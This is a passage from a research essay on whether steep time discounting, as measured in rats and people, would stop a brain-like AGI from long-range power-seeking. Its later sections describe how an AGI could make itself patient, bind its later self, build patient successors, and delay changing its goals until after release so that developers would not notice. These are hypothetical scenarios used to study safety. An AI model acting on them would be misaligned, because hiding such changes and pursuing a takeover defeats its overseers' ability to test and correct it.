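Someone can prefer $500 now to $750 in a year without being impatient. If prices rise by 50% in that year, the two sums buy the same amount. The person may also doubt that the $750 will come, or need money for this month's rent. Ruggeri and colleagues found more discounting in countries with higher inflation and greater inequality, and they consider it rational to prefer immediate money in such conditions. Their results also don't fit a single steep discount rate, because people in countries with severe hyperinflation discounted future gains extremely steeply but did not do the same with payments they would have to make.

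For animals, the main alternative explanation is that they are trying to get as much food as possible per minute. Suppose a rat repeatedly chooses between one pellet now and two pellets after three seconds, with a two-second gap before each new choice. Taking the immediate pellet earns it one pellet every two seconds, while waiting earns it two every five seconds, which is a lower rate. With a ten-second gap, waiting earns more food per minute. This rat cares about all its future food equally, but it looks impatient when the gaps are short.

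The same reasoning produces a hyperbolic curve. Let the gap be T seconds, with no food during it. A reward of size r after a delay then gives a rate of r/(T + delay), and an immediate reward of size s gives s/T. Setting these equal gives

s = r / (1 + delay ÷ T)

which is exactly the hyperbolic formula with k equal to 1/T. If the rat could also find food elsewhere at a rate ρ during the gap, the top of the fraction becomes r − ρ × delay, because waiting now costs it those other meals. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, derive both parts of this result for a general environment. They conclude that hyperbolic discounting, long treated as a sign of irrationality, is what an agent that maximizes its reward rate would show.

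Animals make mistakes, however. Experimenters usually add a pause after the smaller, sooner reward so that every trial lasts equally long. Taking that reward then saves no time, so an animal that maximized its reward rate would always wait, but animals often don't. Sutlief and colleagues suggest that animals give too little weight to time spent outside the option they are considering. That could explain why they are close to optimal when they accept or refuse a single offer but too hasty when they choose between two. In earlier experiments, clearly signaling the pause made animals more willing to wait.

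Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, interpret the impatience more literally, as discounting of delayed rewards. Their rats stayed too long at one food source before moving to another, and also chose smaller, sooner rewards in the standard intertemporal choice task. A model with separate discounts for short-term and long-term rewards fitted both behaviors better than a model in which rats merely overlooked pauses. Hayden's *Time discounting and time preference in animals* (2016) reviews the wider literature and finds very little evidence that choosing the sooner reward shows impulsiveness. He thinks animals may be trying to get the most reward, but with limited reasoning.

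This dispute matters for AGI safety because an agent that maximizes its reward rate over an unlimited future is the kind of undiscounted agent that the strongest power-seeking theorems describe. In a laboratory, it might value food delayed by 12 seconds at half as much as immediate food, yet still spend a year on a scheme that permanently doubled its food supply. If animals work this way, an AGI with motivation copied from theirs would look impatient in small repeated choices, but that impatience would not curb its long-range power-seeking.

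### Why impatience might evolve

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive impatience from an agent's circumstances. Under their rule, an agent waits as long as the reward's percentage growth rate is higher than the agent's discount rate. For example, if a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount each day, an agent that discounts at 5% a day should collect it on day 20. Each extra day adds more than 5% to the reward until then, and less afterwards.

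They then list what could make an agent discount a future reward. It might die before collecting the food, a competitor might take it, or it might rot. Death explains little of the impatience that researchers measure, which is 10 to 100 times stronger than mortality alone would produce. A 1% risk of dying each year, for example, would give a half-life of about 69 years. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that the rest comes from what an animal misses while it waits, from dislike of uncertain returns, and from the need to stay above subsistence. An agent with barely enough to eat can't give up food now to get more later, so it looks extremely impatient whatever its attitude to the future.

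Most of these causes would be weak or absent for an AGI with a steady supply of electricity, so it would not become impatient for the reasons that animals did. If its designers copied the brain's ability to adjust to circumstances but not the impatience itself, a safe and well-supplied AGI might learn that waiting is worthwhile.

One cause of impatience does carry over, because humans might shut the AGI down or retrain it before a reward arrives. But this risk is a poor source of safety because a successful takeover removes it, as in Saklakov's model. To curb power-seeking, the impatience has to remain no matter how secure the AGI becomes.

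### The shape of the curve

Under exponential discounting, an agent whose weights halve after a day will wait about 10 days for a thousandfold gain. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight after a delay is 1/(1 + k × delay), so the gain exactly makes up for the delay when

break-even delay = (G − 1) / k

where G is again the number of times larger the later reward is. If the weight halves after one day, k is 1 per day, and the agent will wait 999 days for the same thousandfold gain.

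The difference widens as the gain grows, because each doubling of the gain roughly doubles the hyperbolic agent's longest wait. Designers who underestimated the gain by a factor of a thousand would underestimate that wait by about the same factor, losing the exponential curve's main advantage. The next table shows the results of both formulas for the measured values.

| Delay that halves the weight | Gain | Longest wait, exponential | Longest wait, hyperbolic |
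|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds (rats) | 1,000 times | 2 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| | 1 million times | 4 minutes | 143 days |
| 33 seconds (people watching a clock) | 1,000 times | 5 minutes | 9 hours |
| | 1 million times | 11 minutes | about a year |
| 52 days (people offered delays in days) | 1,000 times | 1.4 years | 142 years |
| | 1 million times | 2.8 years | 142,000 years |

The last column is not a forecast. The experiments behind it used small rewards, and the longest delay the rats faced was 16 seconds. The 142-year wait for students in Shanghai is longer than a human life, and a person has little use for a million times as many coins. People may also become more patient as the stakes rise. About 14% of the participants in the 61-country study took $500 now over $550 in a year, or made an equivalent choice, but waited when both sums were ten times larger.

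A further difficulty is that tests with short delays barely distinguish curves that diverge enormously later. Tannira and Bettencourt show how a whole family of curves can arise from uncertainty about risk. Suppose that an agent doesn't know whether the chance of losing a reward is high or low. Each possible risk gives an exponential curve, and the agent averages them. After a long delay, the high-risk possibilities contribute almost nothing to the average, and the slow decline of the low-risk ones takes over. The average is

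weight = (1 + average risk × delay ÷ n)⁻ⁿ

where n is smaller the more uncertain the agent is. When n is 1 this is the ordinary hyperbola, and as n grows it approaches an exponential.

Three agents can each halve a reward's weight after one day but discount longer delays differently. After two days, the exponential agent keeps 25% of the weight, an agent with n = 2 keeps 30%, and the hyperbolic agent keeps 33%. Researchers might easily fail to tell them apart in a noisy experiment. Yet for a thousandfold gain, the agents will wait up to 10, 74 and 999 days, respectively.

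### Many timescales at once

An average over discount rates can also arise without uncertainty. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) built a simulated agent from many small learners, each discounting exponentially at its own rate, and the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically.

Something similar may happen in the brain. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained mice to associate four smells with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.4 seconds. They recorded how strongly individual dopamine neurons responded to each smell. All the neurons they analyzed were expected to respond less to smells that signaled a longer wait, but the response fell sharply in some and gently in others. The average discount factor across 50 neurons was 0.56 per second,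 which is a half-life of about 1.2 seconds. Discount factors one standard deviation below and above that average give half-lives of about 0.7 and 2.7 seconds.

An exponential curve fitted individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one, so the hyperbolic behavior of whole animals could come from combining neurons that each discount exponentially. When the researchers recorded some of the same neurons while mice moved along a virtual corridor, neurons with gentler discounts in one task tended to have gentler discounts in the other, which suggests that the discount rate is a property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* finds the slowest dopamine signals in the lower part of the rat striatum and the fastest towards its upper outer edge.

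A set of discounts also preserves information about a reward's delay that a single discount loses. Suppose the value one neuron assigns to a reward halves with each second of delay, while the value another assigns halves every four seconds. A reward of 8 units four seconds away is then worth 0.5 to the first and 4 to the second. Doubling the reward doubles both values but leaves their ratio at 8, so the delay can be worked out from the ratio. Masset and colleagues tested this idea with artificial agents in a simple maze. Agents with three different discount factors could work out when a reward was due regardless of its size, and could recalculate its value using a hyperbolic discount that they hadn't used in learning. Agents with only one discount factor did much worse.

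A designer could therefore make each learning signal impatient and still get an AGI that weighs the future quite differently when it acts. The mouse data give some support to this concern, since the neurons' discount factors did not correlate with the discounting that the researchers inferred from how fast the mice licked in anticipation of water. Noise limits how far this can go in practice, because a signal with a half-life of a second contains almost no information about a reward next month. But the recordings don't rule out slower signals elsewhere in the brain, and the experiment could not have detected a half-life of weeks because its delays were shorter than ten seconds.

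Mixing in a small amount of patience is enough to matter. Suppose an AGI gives 99% of its weight to a discount with a half-life of one day and 1% to a discount with a half-life of ten years. A reward two days away keeps 25.7% of its weight, compared with 25% under the one-day discount alone. For a reward a year away, the one-day part contributes almost nothing, but the reward still keeps about 0.9% of its weight, which is nearly all of the patient 1%.

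| Gain | Longest wait, one-day half-life only | Longest wait with 1% on a ten-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 5.6 days | 6.6 days |
| 100 times | 6.6 days | 15 days |
| 200 times | 7.6 days | 10 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 days | 33 years |

For modest gains, the two agents behave almost identically. Once the gain is well above a hundredfold, the patient 1% determines the AGI's choice, and it will wait for decades. Developers who tested it with small rewards over a few days would find it impatient. The safety of such a design depends on its slowest timescale, which is hard to infer from the average half-life.

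### Human-style and animal-style settings

The takeover in the earlier example needs 30 days without reward. With human-style discounting, as measured with delays in days, a reward a month away keeps about two thirds of its weight. A payoff about 60% larger is enough to justify the wait, whichever curve the AGI follows. The exponential curve's half-life is 52 days, too long to meet the 43-day limit for an AGI that gains only safety from shutdown. An AGI with the longer half-lives implied by the $500 questions would be even more patient. Human-style impatience would rule out slow projects with small returns, but very little of what people worry about.

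Animal-style discounting is more promising, but only with an exponential curve. If the weight on a reward halves with every 12 seconds of delay, a month is more than 200,000 half-lives, and no gain could make up for the wait. Even a gain of 10³⁰ times, the forum proposal's extreme estimate, would justify waiting only about 20 minutes. If the curve is instead hyperbolic and falls to half at 12 seconds, the AGI would wait a month for a gain of about 210,000 times. That requirement still rules out many takeovers, particularly if the AGI's goal has a cap, but an AGI with an uncapped goal like making paperclips could expect to gain far more.

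A designer who wanted impatience to prevent a month-long takeover would have to give the AGI the textbook exponential discount curve, with the timescale measured in animal experiments and no slower discount mixed in. Neither people nor rats appear to discount this way.

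## Would an impatient AGI carry out its plans, and would it stay impatient?

Hyperbolic discounting leaves enough weight on distant rewards to make long plans attractive. But an agent that discounts this way may not carry out its plans, because its preferences can reverse as a reward gets close. Preferences that change merely because time passes are called *time-inconsistent*.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give the example of an agent that values a reward at half its size when it is one day away and a third when it is two days away. On Monday it plans to pass up 16 units of reward on Tuesday for 30 on Wednesday, because it values them at 8 and 10. On Tuesday it takes the 16, because it values the 30 at only 15.

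The reversal happens because, for a hyperbolic agent, one more day of delay halves a reward's weight when the alternative is immediate, but reduces it by only about 3% when both rewards are a month away. For an exponential agent with a half-life of a day, the extra day always halves the weight, so its ranking of the two rewards never changes.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, build on the economist Robert Strotz's result that if a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only kind that guarantees consistent plans. To keep its plans from one day to the next, an agent must change the weights of all future rewards in the same proportion. But if weights depend only on delay, each reward will have tomorrow the weight that a reward one day nearer has today. Both conditions hold only if each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's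 weight by the same factor, which is exponential discounting.

An agent can also be consistent if it weights rewards by calendar date instead of by delay, whatever the shape of its discount curve. The oracle whose rewards count in full until a cut-off date is consistent for this reason. An AGI that always cares only about the next hour has a cut-off that keeps moving, so it can be inconsistent. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. An agent that cares only about the present step and the next one always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

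### Always starting tomorrow

Human-style impatience could stall a long plan in much the same way. Suppose a step in the plan means giving up 6 units of reward now to gain 8 later, and the agent counts any later gain or loss at half its value. This is a simple case of *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, which the economist David Laibson introduced as an approximation to hyperbolic discounting that is easier to analyze (*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, 2026).

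- Starting today scores −6 + 8/2 = −2.
- Starting tomorrow scores (−6 + 8)/2 = +1.

The agent therefore plans to start tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the downside is immediate again and the scores are the same, so the agent puts the step off for another day. It keeps doing this and never starts the plan, even though it never decides to abandon it.

A larger payoff alone doesn't end the delay. Putting off the cost by a day makes it feel like 3 units instead of 6, so if the payoff stays the same, waiting always looks better by 3 units. But if each day of delay reduces the payoff by more than 6 units, that loss feels like more than 3, and the agent starts today. The payoff must also be more than 12 units for the step to seem worth taking at all.

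A takeover that would earn an AGI a thousand units a day fits this second case, because the AGI loses a thousand units for every day it delays. The risk of being shut down in the meantime gives it even more reason not to wait. Procrastination therefore protects better against modest schemes that can wait than against the schemes people fear most.

A brain-like AGI might also learn to stop procrastinating. If the thought "I'll start tomorrow" never leads to a reward, learning should gradually lower the value attached to it. This could be slow, though, since many people still procrastinate after decades of experience.

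### Binding the later self

Economists call an agent naive if it expects to follow its present plan, and sophisticated if it foresees that it won't. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, a sophisticated person wants to play video games today and clean their room tomorrow, but knows that tomorrow they will want to play again. So they might clean half the room today, or promise to pay a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow night.

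In the example of the 6-unit step, a sophisticated agent would give up as much as 1 unit today for a guarantee that it will start tomorrow. As software, an AGI could probably get such a guarantee with little effort. It could schedule a program to take the step automatically, or give the job to another system with instructions to ignore any later change of mind.

Miller and Yampolskiy also consider harsher methods, such as the AGI reducing its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupting its information, so that the later self trusts the old plan more than its own judgment. They point out that this works badly if the later self will face situations too varied for the earlier self to cover with instructions. Taking over a company or a country would involve many such situations, and a weaker, less intelligent AGI would also be less likely to succeed.

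An AGI that can't bind itself can still take into account what it will do later. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game and look for an *equilibrium*, a plan that no single self would want to deviate from, given what the others will do. The agent that collected nothing forever does much better this way, because it can wait one step and then take the 2/3, knowing that if it waited again it would have to wait twice.

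Foresight can also make an agent give up on a good plan. In another of their examples, the agent can take a sure reward that it currently values at 8, or start a plan that it values at 9 if it follows through. It predicts that its next self will abandon the plan halfway, leaving only 5, so it takes the 8. Similarly, in Laibson's model, people who understand their own inconsistency still save less than exponential discounters would. An AGI like this might accumulate money more slowly even if it correctly predicted its own future choices.

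Finding an equilibrium can be hard, however. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove that one exists in a broad class of settings if the agent may choose partly at random. Their method for approximating it works when discounting is strong enough. With weaker discounting, it can alternate between two policies forever, even in an example with two states. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria as very limited for agents that learn and act in continuous time.

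### Experiments with artificial agents

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested discount functions on a planning agent that already knew how its small world worked. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4, or it could forgo rewards for six steps and then receive 1,000. The researchers ran the agent for 200 steps and counted how often it departed from the plan it had made one step earlier.

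With exponential discounting, it never did. At discount factors up to 0.4, it always took the small reward and earned 792 in total, while at 0.6 and above it always waited and earned 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered between the two, which the researchers attributed to errors in its search for the best plan.

In one run with hyperbolic discounting, the agent departed from its plan 200 times. At every step it planned to take the small reward once more before setting off for the large one, but then it took the small reward again. Lamont and colleagues call this "eternally procrastinating", but it happened at only one of the 11 settings they tried, where k was 1.8. That exact setting is unreliable because their description of what k does conflicts with their formula. The experiment shows that hyperbolic discounting can stall a plan, but gives no reason to expect it usually will.

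They also tried *power discounting*, in which a reward's weight depends on the agent's age when the reward arrives, falling roughly in proportion to 1/age. Because each date's weight is fixed, the agent is consistent, and it never departed from its plan. But it took the small reward for about the first 100 steps, then occasionally collected the large one, and by the end went for the large one every time. The delay that halves a reward's weight is always about equal to the agent's present age. An AGI built this way could therefore appear impatient throughout a week of tests, yet be willing to wait years by the time it was a few years old.

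*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) continues this trend with learning agents. It compares two ways to give an agent hyperbolic discounting in Atari video games. The older method applies the discount curve anew at every moment, so the agent is always equally impatient. The new method applies it once, from the start of the game, and the agent keeps the preferences it had then. The agent using the new method did better in 39 of 50 games, with a mean improvement of about 40% and a median of 18%. It kept a considerable advantage when both agents had the same information about elapsed time.

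Moghimi and colleagues call their method time-consistent, but it achieves this by committing the agent to a plan in advance. Cao and Wang explain that the plan that is best for the first self needn't be what a later self would choose. The commitment also makes the agent more patient as the game goes on. With k equal to 1, one more step of delay reduces a reward's weight by half at the start, but by only a tenth after about nine steps. The count of steps restarts with each new game, but it might never restart for an AGI that ran continuously. Developers who wanted better performance could therefore remove most of an AGI's impatience while keeping its discount curve.

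### Would it remove its own impatience?

One objection in the forum debate about short half-lives was that a competent AGI would notice an artificial limit that obstructs its goals and work to remove it, as a person struggles against weakness of will. The reply was that the discount is part of those goals, so by becoming patient the AGI would only trade rewards it cares about for ones it doesn't.

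The reply is right in theory for exponential discounting. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves that an agent with a constant exponential discount "will not choose to modify its utility function or temporal discount". The agent judges every possible change by its present goals and discount, and by that standard a more patient version of itself would make worse choices. The proof assumes that nothing else can alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a definite gain.

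Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, drop the assumption of a definite gain, but show that the result holds only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goals. An agent that doesn't foresee these effects may change itself by accident, and one that judges the future by the goals it will have later has reason to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy.

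Everitt and colleagues model changes to goals rather than discounts, but the last mistake could also lead an agent to choose patience. One unit of reward per step forever is worth 2 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 100 at 0.99, so an agent that judged becoming patient by its later discount factor would find it very attractive. A brain-like AGI would judge the idea with its present value function, which is safer. However, it would have learned that function from experience, which may be a poor guide to a change it has never tried.

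The theory also leaves largely open how hard an impatient AGI would try to stay impatient. Suppose it discounts future reward with a half-life of an hour and expects a steady reward. Rewards more than 24 hours away make up about 0.000006% of the value it sees in the future, equivalent to less than a thousandth of a second of reward now. It therefore has hardly any reason to avoid becoming patient, though it has no reason of its own to do so. It would agree to become patient tomorrow in exchange for a slightly larger immediate reward.

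Other agents might well make such an offer. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes two AGIs with different goals that each change to weigh both sets of goals equally, so that they can trust one another. The paper notes that such a change earns less trust if the AGI can easily reverse it. A business partner might likewise want proof that an AGI will still care about a joint venture next year, and be willing to pay up front for that proof.

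Financial markets could have a similar effect without any change to the AGI. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially at that rate. At 5% a year, the present value of future money halves with about every 14 years of delay, however impatient the agent is about everything else. If an AGI could start a company that would pay it $1 million a year from now, it could borrow about $950,000 against that today. But lenders would have to trust it to finish the job, and an AGI known to lose interest in its projects within hours might not find any who did.

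### How a hyperbolic AGI could become patient

A hyperbolic discounter has a reason of its own to change. On Monday it wants its Tuesday self to wait for the 30 units, and it knows that the Tuesday self won't. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could rewrite its discounting so that every later self uses Monday's weights. If the original weight is 1/(1 + delay), the new one is

weight = 1 / (1 + delay + time since the change)

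On Tuesday, one day after the change, the 16 units still count as 16/2 = 8 and the 30 as 30/3 = 10, as they did on Monday, so the agent waits for the 30. The change is more secure than a bribe or a threat because the later self shares the earlier self's preferences and doesn't want to undo it.

The rewrite is meant only to make the AGI consistent, but it also makes it patient. The days on which Monday's self discounted steeply soon pass, leaving only the flat part of the curve:

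| Time since the change | Delay that halves a reward's weight |
|---|---|
| None | 1 day |
| A week | 8 days |
| 30 days | 31 days |
| A year | 366 days |

After a year, a reward 30 days away keeps 92% of its weight, so having to go a month without reward would do little to deter the AGI from a takeover.

Other inconsistent discounters change even faster. Suppose an agent gives every day after today half the weight of today, and fixes those weights to their dates. Tomorrow it will have no impatience left, because every remaining day counts the same. The AGI in the earlier example, with 99% of its weight on a one-day half-life and 1% on a ten-year half-life, is also inconsistent. If it fixed its weights today, the two parts would be equal in under a week, and after two weeks the patient part would make up more than 99% of the total.

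Some doubt that an inconsistent AGI would change its own goals. In an older forum discussion, a commenter argued that an agent's earlier and later selves merely have different goals, as two people do, and could bargain with each other. Miller and Yampolskiy give other reasons the AGI might not make the change: its developers may have blocked changes to its goals, it may dislike being changed, or it may be able to bind itself in other ways.

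An impatient AGI might also wait to make itself patient until it is no longer under human control, so that its developers don't learn it can change its goals. They would see it procrastinate throughout testing, and it would become patient only after release. Waiting like this would require a long plan, but hyperbolic discounters can make long plans, and if rewriting its goals takes only a moment, it would have little work to put off.

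### What it would build into successors

Even an AGI that never altered itself might write the code for its replacement or train other systems to help it. An AGI that discounts hyperbolically would have the same reason to fix the discount weights in a successor as in itself. The successor would begin with its maker's impatience and lose it over time.

An AGI that discounts exponentially would want a successor that does well by the AGI's own standards. If its discounting has a half-life of an hour, that means doing well today, since what the successor does in a week counts for less than a 10⁵⁰th of what it does now. Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that a perfect planner would still choose a successor that acts as well as possible by its maker's standards, but a real planner would make errors that matter far more by those standards than what the successor does in a week. One forum commenter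 gave the example of an AI that cares only about the next five minutes, which doesn't mind building a patient AI as long as that AI does the right things in its first five minutes.

A patient successor with harmful aims could easily meet that standard, because it would have reason to behave well while it was weak. The impatient AGI would have little reason to check its successor for such aims, and it would choose a patient design if that were quicker to build or slightly more useful at first. To keep the next generation impatient, developers would have to check the successor's discounting themselves, or reward the AGI immediately for getting it right.

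## Why do impatient people spend decades gaining power and building institutions?

People discount steeply in experiments, yet some still spend decades building fortunes, political careers and organizations that outlive them. Steep discounting may therefore not stop a brain-like AGI from seeking power either, even though in theory a steep enough discount would lead it to pass up any campaign for power that takes years to succeed.

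This objection assumes that ambitious people are about as impatient as everyone else. If they are unusually patient, their careers fit the theory, and an AGI with much less patience might not seek power. It also matters whether someone who works toward a goal for thirty years is waiting all that time for a reward or getting one every week.

### Robert Moses and the Triborough Bridge

Robert Moses (1888–1981) never won an election and lost heavily when he ran for governor of New York in 1934. Yet for more than forty years he held appointed posts that gave him control over much of the state's park, bridge and highway construction.

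Moses's most important tool was the public authority, a corporation that a state sets up to build and run something. An authority borrows by selling its own bonds and repays them from the tolls it collects, so it doesn't depend on taxes. New York founded the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 to build a bridge linking Manhattan, Queens and the Bronx, and the authority was supposed to close once the tolls had paid off its bonds. In the late 1930s Moses drafted changes to the law that let it sell bonds for new projects before it had repaid the old ones, so it never had to close as long as it kept borrowing. Its powers also became part of its contracts with bondholders, which made it hard for later mayors and governors to take them away.

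| What Moses did | What it brought soon | What it brought late |
|---|---|---|
| Ran state parks, from 1924 | An office and staff at once; a popular beach park, Jones Beach, in 1929 | Control of state park policy until 1963 |
| Ran city parks, from 1934 | Hundreds of repaired parks and playgrounds within a year | Control of city parks until 1960 |
| Built the Triborough Bridge, from 1934 | An open bridge, and its tolls, in 1936 | Money for other bridges and tunnels over three decades |
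| Rewrote the authority's powers, late 1930s | A second large bridge, the Bronx–Whitestone, in 1939 | Independence from elected officials until 1968 |

The last row looks most like a long-range plan for power, because the legal changes protected Moses for about thirty years. But they took little work and also helped him get his next bridge, so he didn't need to care about the 1960s to find them worthwhile.

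Even the early rewards took years to arrive, though. Jones Beach opened five years after Moses took charge of the state's parks. If he had discounted exponentially with a half-life of 52 days, the figure for students offered money after a delay of days, the opening would have had less than a 30-billionth of its full value to him when he started. If he had discounted hyperbolically, with value also falling to half at 52 days, it would have had nearly 3%. So either Moses was far more patient than that exponential discounter, or the work rewarded him along the way, through praise, deference and the pleasure of drawing up plans.

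The historical record shows when his rewards arrived, but not which of them he was working for. He could persist without success, since he spent years in his twenties on a failed plan to reform the city's civil service. Nobody measured his discount rate. Researchers have had to study larger groups of less famous ambitious people to find out whether such people are unusually patient.

### Are richer people more patient?

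*Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) measured the patience of 3,620 Danes in their thirties and early forties and compared it with official records of their wealth. Each person repeatedly divided real money between payments in 8 and 16 weeks. Money left for the later date earned between 5% and 25% interest over the extra 8 weeks.

The most patient third ranked six or seven percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third throughout 2001 to 2015. Education made about as much difference as patience, and parents' wealth about twice as much. When the researchers controlled for income, education, school grades, parents' wealth and attitudes to risk, among other things, about three quarters of the association with patience remained. They think patient people are wealthier because they save more.

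Having money might also make it easier to wait. But in a separate survey, 2,548 Danes answered questions about their time preferences when they were 18 to 21, and their answers predicted their wealth about thirty years later. This makes it less likely that the effect of wealth on patience explains the whole association.

Patience gives people only a weak advantage. On its own, it accounts for about 1% of the variation in wealth rank, so many impatient people are rich. It may matter more for great fortunes, because the difference in kroner associated with patience is about three times as large at the 95th percentile of wealth as on average. But a sample of a few thousand people who grew up in Copenhagen can't show much about billionaires.

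A different problem for the objection is that the participants seem to have saved more than their measured discount rates would predict. Those rates averaged between 39% and 51% a year, so a future reward lost half its value to them with about every two years of delay. Someone who discounts at 45% a year should save one krone for ten years only if it will grow to at least 41. At 5% interest, it grows to about 1.6. Yet the median participant had accumulated about 486,000 kroner (roughly $75,000), including home equity and pension savings. Some of that saving may have been compulsory, and a house is also useful right away. Still, people don't seem to plan their lives by the discount rates they show in experiments. Epper and colleagues suggest that participants treat each choice in an experiment separately from the rest of their finances.

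*Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022), a study of 80,000 people in 76 countries, also implies that people are much more patient over a lifetime. The study measured patience by asking people to choose between hypothetical payments today and larger ones in a year, and to rate how patient they were. It then used an economic model in which patience affects how much people save and how long they study. The basic version of the model needed yearly discount factors of 0.93 to 0.95, or half-lives of about 10 to 14 years, to match the observed links between patience, income and education.

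The same study found that average patience explains about 40% of the variation in income between countries (on a logarithmic scale). The association is much weaker between individuals:

| Comparison | Income associated with one standard deviation more patience |
|---|---|
| Between people in the same country | 5% higher |
| Between regions of the same country | 19% higher |
| Between countries | more than 5 times as high |

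Part of this difference probably comes from errors in measuring individual patience, which average out across a country. But Sunde and colleagues argue that patient people also make one another more productive, because each can work with better-educated colleagues and better equipment. These are correlations, and prosperity might make people patient, although the link remained when the researchers controlled for inflation, interest rates, life expectancy and the quality of institutions.

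If patience does benefit a group more than an individual, that would matter for AGI because developers would set the patience of every copy at once. A small increase in patience that hardly changed what one copy achieved alone might have a much larger effect on what a million copies achieved by trading and working together.

### Are founders and politicians more patient?

Most wealthy people have little power over others. People who found companies or win elections are closer to the kind of people the objection is about, and they aren't unusually patient.

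*Risk and Time Preferences of Entrepreneurs* (Andersen, Di Girolamo and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment at a Copenhagen trade fair, where 125 visitors chose between 300 kroner soon and a larger sum up to a year later. The 55 who owned a firm had a yearly discount rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the others, roughly 26% against 28%. At either rate, a reward loses half its value when delayed by about three years. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.084).

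Gutierrez Moreno, Sloof and Crilly found in *Time Is Not Money!* that founders were less patient about money than non-founders, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They surveyed 203 business students and checked three years later which of them had started companies. When choosing between a smaller sum now and €100 in six months, the future founders valued the later €100 at about €7 less than the other students did. In a second study, this time with hypothetical choices, company founders again gave less weight to future money than salaried workers did.

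Students also imagined a research job and chose between some extra work now and two extra hours in six months, knowing that a few of them would actually have to do the work. The future founders treated the two later hours as about 21 minutes less work than the other students did. So founders may take on long projects partly because work far in the future seems small to them.

Suppose a new company will require 10 units of unpleasant work a year from now and bring 16 units of reward in three years. A person who discounts both with a two-year half-life values the work at −7.1 and the reward at 5.7, so they take an ordinary job. If they discount only the work more steeply, with a six-month half-life, it counts as −2.5 against the same 5.7, and starting the company looks like a good idea. The work will feel like the full 10 units when it arrives, but by then the founder may have hired staff and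 signed a lease, which would make it harder to quit.

In this case, steeper discounting leads someone into a long project. An AGI could make the same mistake if its designers applied a steeper discount to effort or risk than to reward. But the evidence for the effect is mixed. In the second study, recent founders and salaried workers did not differ significantly, by the usual standard, in how they discounted future work (p = 0.077). Recent founders did discount it more than established entrepreneurs, which may mean that people discount future work less once they have done it, or that those who discount it most tend to give up. Of the 48 students who became founders, 26 were still running a business six years after the first survey, and only one of the surviving companies had more than 50 employees.

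In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave members of parliament (MPs) in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decision tasks as ordinary citizens. One task measured how large the later return on an investment had to be before people would wait two years for it. The averages below come from the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* and are in the task's own units. A lower number means more patience.

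| Country | MPs | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Canada | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| Israel | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| All three | 14.3 | 14.6 |

Overall, politicians and citizens needed almost the same return for waiting, although the article's abstract calls politicians' time preferences "distinct". Canadian MPs were somewhat more patient than Canadian citizens, while Israeli MPs were, if anything, less patient than Israeli citizens.

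MPs differed more clearly from citizens in their willingness to continue a disappointing project. In one scenario, a government loan program had fallen short of its projected return after five years, and officials asked for another $100 million. About 84% of MPs voted to continue it, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues see this as a tendency to put more money into a failing project because so much has already been spent on it. That reading is open to doubt, because officials in the scenario predicted that the extra money would pay for itself and recover the earlier loss, and because MPs were no more willing to continue when the earlier loss was larger. Whether it comes from stubbornness or from trust in officials, this willingness can keep a project going for years without much patience.

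Politicians also support long-term projects when they expect voters to approve. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada to choose between patching a failing bridge to last another 10 years and building a new one that would last at least 60 years but take five years to finish and disrupt traffic in the meantime. Politicians who believed that voters think about the long term were more likely to choose the new bridge. The researchers found no sign that politicians became more short-sighted as an election approached.

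Politicians may simply assume voters think as they do. But if they are responding to voters, an impatient politician could support a 60-year bridge because it is popular today. An AGI might do the same if its developers or customers rewarded it for ambitious plans before the results were in.

### Does power make people more patient?

Having power may make people more patient. In *Power and reduced temporal discounting* (2013), Priyanka Joshi and Nathanael Fast argue that feeling powerful strengthens people's connection with their future selves, which makes them more willing to wait for a larger reward. In the first of their four experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful People Are Looking Out For Their Future Selves*, they randomly assigned each participant to be a team's manager or one of its workers. The managers were less likely to discount future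 rewards. Because the assignment was random, the managers can't have got their role by being more patient.

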